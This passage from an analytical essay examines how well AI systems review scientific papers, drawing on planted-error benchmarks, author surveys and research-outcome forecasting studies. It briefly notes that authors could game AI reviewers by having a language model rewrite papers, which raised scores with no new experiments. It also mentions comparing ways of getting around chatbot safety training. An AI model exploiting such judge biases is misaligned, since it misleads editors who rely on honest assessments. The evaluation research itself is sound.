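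The survey is large enough that noise is a minor concern, but its results could be biased in several ways. Only 575 responses from authors concerned AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and the authors who answered may not have been typical. They also knew which review came from an AI. Authors whose papers did badly could blame the human reviewers, who gave scores, but not the AI, which gave none. Resentment over rejection can't be the whole explanation, though, because Biswas and colleagues found that authors rated the AI as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

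Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors tend to rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference would have favoured the AI. But the preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors than among committee members, so the different mix of respondents is unlikely to have created it.

Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not think AI reviews are better than human ones. The AAAI ratings do not support this, since authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Li's narrower objection is stronger. Journals often require authors to answer every point in a review, but AAAI did not require this for the AI review, and authors might like a long list of minor criticisms much less if they had to answer each one.

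### From better reviews to better decisions

A review can help authors improve a paper without helping an editor decide whether to publish it. Turner thinks the Harvard results justify a larger role for AI in helping authors, but leaves publication decisions to an accountable person. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers or editors made better decisions, and rapidPeer's reviewers were not trying to help editors decide.

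At AAAI, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. About 47% thought it had found problems a human would have struggled to notice, and 49% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The AI reviews therefore seem to have changed few opinions even though people found them useful, and we can't tell from the survey whether the changes were for the better.

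Shared bias is more dangerous in decisions than in advice. An author can ignore a bad suggestion, but a conference that relied on one AI would apply the same mistake to every paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that human reviewers' biases partly cancel out because they differ from person to person, while an AI's do not. Authors could also learn to exploit the AI's biases. When the researchers had a language model rewrite papers without adding any experiments, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

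NeurIPS ran a more controlled test in 2026. According to the same paper, the organisers randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which group had written them. This design avoids many of the problems with the AAAI survey, and area chairs should know more about the papers than the Harvard editors did. But it still measures how good the reviews seem to area chairs. To test the effect on decisions, organisers could send the same papers to two committees, give AI reviews to only one, and compare both sets of decisions with later evidence about the papers.

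## Tests that have an answer key

Researchers can test an AI reviewer against facts instead of opinions by planting errors in papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and checked whether twelve AI reviewers found them.

When an error is known in advance, the reference label no longer depends on whether people notice it. Suppose that 30% of human reviewers would spot the error. An AI that reports it will match one random reviewer 30% of the time and a majority of five reviewers only 16% of the time. With 25 reviewers the figure falls to about 2%, so collecting more opinions makes the AI look worse even though it is right. If the AI is scored against the list of planted errors instead, it is right every time. A judge that always gave the consensus verdict would miss this error, so another judge can score above the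 label ceiling. Only mistakes in the answer key or the scoring keep the highest possible score below 100%, and researchers can show that a judge is right where most people are wrong.

### Judging with and without a key

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They left one copy of each paper unchanged and made three more with up to four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. The errors had three levels of severity. One subtle error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, and one blatant error changed 14 galaxies to 140.

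Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compared each review with the list of planted errors and voted on which ones the reviewer had found. Their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A similar panel, without a list, voted on whether general criticisms of the unchanged papers were valid. Those votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, although these judges had the full paper and one of them was a stronger model.

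The first task mostly involves looking something up, so the high correlation does not show that AI judges are reliable in general. Part of the gap may also be statistical. If each judge rejected 10% of the criticisms, a correlation of 0.45 would still mean that two judges agreed on 90% of them, compared with about 96% for the planted errors. Most of the agreement on criticisms would come from both judges accepting them, as in the Carnegie Mellon study.

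One of the researchers checked the first panel's work on one astrophysics paper without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 127 of the 132. In the other five cases, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher had not. Those five are about one in nine of the detections the panel credited on this paper, so the published rates may be slightly high. The check covered only 12 planted errors and one annotator. Nobody checked the other panel, which worked without a list and was less consistent.

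The table lists some of the reviewers and the percentage of planted errors each one found. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one gave almost 6,000 words of instructions. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which reads the cited papers and runs code to check calculations.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
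| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Stanford's Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

A model can score low because nobody asked it to look for errors. A 471-word prompt that described the four kinds of error raised GPT-5.5's scores to 68.9% and 76.1%, about the same as Skepthical's. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, yet it found almost no errors, even in machine-learning papers. Its small size and age may explain most of this, but the result shows that a model can learn to write reviews without learning to find errors.

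The judges rated fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms of the unchanged papers as false. These figures are less reliable than the detection rates because they partly depend on the less consistent panel. Skepthical's own mathematics module also classified which mathematical criticisms were false. This probably favoured Skepthical, since some of its criticisms had already passed the same check.

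### Other planted-error tests

Detection rates depend on how hard the researchers make the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had to replace the first set of errors because it was too easy for the models. The final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers, of which the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the other seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Running the same model three times turned up no further errors, but adding different models did, so each model's misses were mostly systematic.

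Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system, OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. Six models together found 83.3%, but would have found more than 99% if their misses had been independent. The models may share blind spots, but the answer key could also be wrong. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be clear errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors. If the whole set is similar, the six models may have found nearly all the real errors, although 40 is a small sample.

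An AI judge that matches reviews to planted errors can also lower the highest possible score. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 conference papers. Its judge, OpenAI's o3, recognised only 86.8% of correct detections, though it almost never credited a reviewer with an error the reviewer had not found. A reviewer that found every contradiction would therefore score about 87%. Researchers can correct for this loss because they can measure it. The planted text may also have made the test too easy, since human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences.

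Some tests have produced much lower detection rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers in which someone had altered a finding, a result or a conclusion, and the best system reported 27% of the errors. An error counted as reported only if the final review listed it as a weakness, so the 27% excludes some errors that the system noted while reading but left out of the review.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the original articles, while another did so for all 200.

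The detection rates show which models were better at finding the planted flaws. The recommendations are harder to score, because nobody knows how many of the articles needed major revision. Hamroun treats the harsh recommendations as mistakes because the articles had already passed review, but published papers also contain errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. Even so, a model that always recommends major revision doesn't help an editor decide which papers need it.

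*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) includes one test with an answer key and one without. In the first, the best model found 36 of 40 planted breaches of a journal's guidelines. In the second, which tested reviewing, the best model raised only 6 of the 12 points that human reviewers had made. Unlike the four missed breaches, the six missed points may not have been failures, since human reviewers often don't raise each other's points either.

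### How many planted errors people find

People usually miss most planted errors. In the best-known experiment, researchers added nine major errors to reports of clinical trials and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part, and they found an average of 2.6 errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers used. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

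Other experiments had similar results. *The Peer Review Process* reports that in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions, so a majority vote would have been wrong.

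GPT-4 did about as well on planted errors in 2023 as Hamroun's best model did in 2026, but on a much easier test. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short papers with one error each and asked GPT-4 directly whether any claim was false. It found seven of the errors, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

The best AI reviewers now find 60% to 80% of planted errors in several tests, compared with about 30% for the *BMJ* reviewers. The comparison is indirect because Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues and Zubeldia and colleagues did not ask people to look for the same errors. GPT-5.5 also made about 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test, far more than a person would. Journals rarely rely on one reviewer, and three people who each find 30% of the errors would together find up to 66%. The best AI reviewers probably find more planted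 errors than one typical person does, but it is much less certain that they find more than a group of reviewers.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Experimental results can also provide an answer key. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI systems which of two ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from papers that had tested both, and each test pair included at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended.

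Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts on language models and related methods, five for each of five topics. On 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The AI system was right 64.4% of the time. It was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for looking up older papers.

Without the answer key, nobody would have seen this difference. If the researchers had used the experts' majority vote as the reference label, and the system's errors were unrelated to the experts', the system would have scored about 50%. The experts' agreement would not have revealed the problem either. Each expert matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which the paper compares to agreement between NeurIPS committees. But as on MT-Bench, the figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people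 tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the system's lead of 16 points has a margin of error of about 20 points. The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers picked these experts using the same questions. The system's accuracy of 77% on all 1,585 test pairs is much more certain, but the experts did not attempt the full set.

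Wen and colleagues conclude that models without this training do no better than chance. Their scoring rule makes that hard to judge, because it counted a model's answer as wrong if the answer changed when the two ideas swapped places. A model that guessed at random in each order would score 25%, so GPT-4.1's 52% before training may reflect some skill. The rule also applied to the trained system but not to the experts, so the comparison may understate the system's lead over them.

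These labels are much less noisy than reviewers' opinions. The researchers compared each pair of ideas on at least three benchmarks, counted the idea that did better on most of them as the winner, and left out ties. In their last round of checks, they found 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At that error rate, a perfect forecaster would score about 97%, while a perfect judge of random NeurIPS papers would match one reviewer on only about 69% of pairs.

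The results may still be biased, because authors have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. A system could then do well by recognising which idea was the authors' own. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the system's accuracy depended little on whether the newer idea had won, and the system was right 63.6% of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas that other researchers had tested.

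Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar advantage over neuroscience experts in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a successor to the work on AI ideas, trains much smaller models to choose between two ideas. The aim is to shortlist ideas worth testing when running hundreds of experiments would be impractical.

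### Citations and acceptance are weaker answer keys

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers make more comments on weaker papers. They compared groups of ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that differed in citations, conference decisions, review scores or a combination of these. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83.0% of pairs, counting ties as half.

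| Stronger group | Weaker group | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | Rejected and never published | 87% | 69–99% |
| Chosen for an award or a talk | Rejected | 66% | 40–89% |
| Highest review scores | Lowest review scores | 94% | 80–100% |
| Best on a combination of these | Worst on a combination of these | 84% | 64–98% |

Three of the four comparisons use papers from opposite extremes, which are much easier to tell apart than random pairs, so the 83.0% is not evidence that the system exceeded the 77% to 78% ceilings for NeurIPS committees' average scores. Accuracy was lowest when the labels came from conference decisions alone. A judge that knew the consensus would get about 83% when comparing accepted and rejected papers, and probably more when the accepted papers are all highlights. The interval around the 66% is too wide to show how close the system came to that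 accuracy.

A citation count is a fact, so a very good forecaster of citations could score close to 100%. But citations are a noisy measure of quality, as the NeurIPS 2014 results suggest. A judge that accurately predicted which topics would become popular could therefore outscore one that accurately assessed only the quality of each paper.

The models may also have memorized the famous papers. GPT-5.5 came out years after these papers, and its training data probably included many discussions of the most cited ones, which could have made it less critical of them. Nguyen and colleagues call all these signals noisy proxies for quality.

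### Correctness, importance and originality

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing. A superhuman score at finding planted errors therefore does not establish superhuman judgment of importance or originality.

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) offer evidence in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* that the two abilities differ. They had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones appeared in the three leading finance journals within two years. Papers with overall scores one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there. The scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's scores showed the same pattern.

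They conclude that language models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Only 6.5% of the 276 papers, about 18, reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between the originality scores and publication. Publication also depends on the opinions of editors and referees, so a model whose ratings of importance differ from theirs might be wrong, or might be detecting something they missed.

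People and AI reviewers tend to comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues found that people wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole, but only 39% of all comments. This doesn't measure what the AI reviewers could judge, because OpenAIReview's instructions tell it to check one passage at a time for specific problems. People and AI can also disagree about how much an error matters. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes in *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker, the human reviewers or both called 100 substantive, but they agreed on only 62 of those.

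Some of what reviewers call importance is a prediction that later evidence can test, and this is the best reply to the objection. If a reviewer expects a method to work better than its rivals, an experiment can show whether it does. In Wen and colleagues' study, the experts' majority vote predicted which method would work better no more accurately than chance, while the trained system did better. Reviewers can also check some claims about originality by looking for an earlier paper with the same result.

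Researchers could go further by recording people's and AI systems' predictions about new papers, then waiting to see which findings other groups reproduce and which methods work elsewhere. This would test much more of a reviewer's job than planted errors do. It would not settle which of two correct, original and useful results matters more, because that depends partly on what people value. There, researchers can compare a judge only with people's opinions, so the label ceiling applies again.
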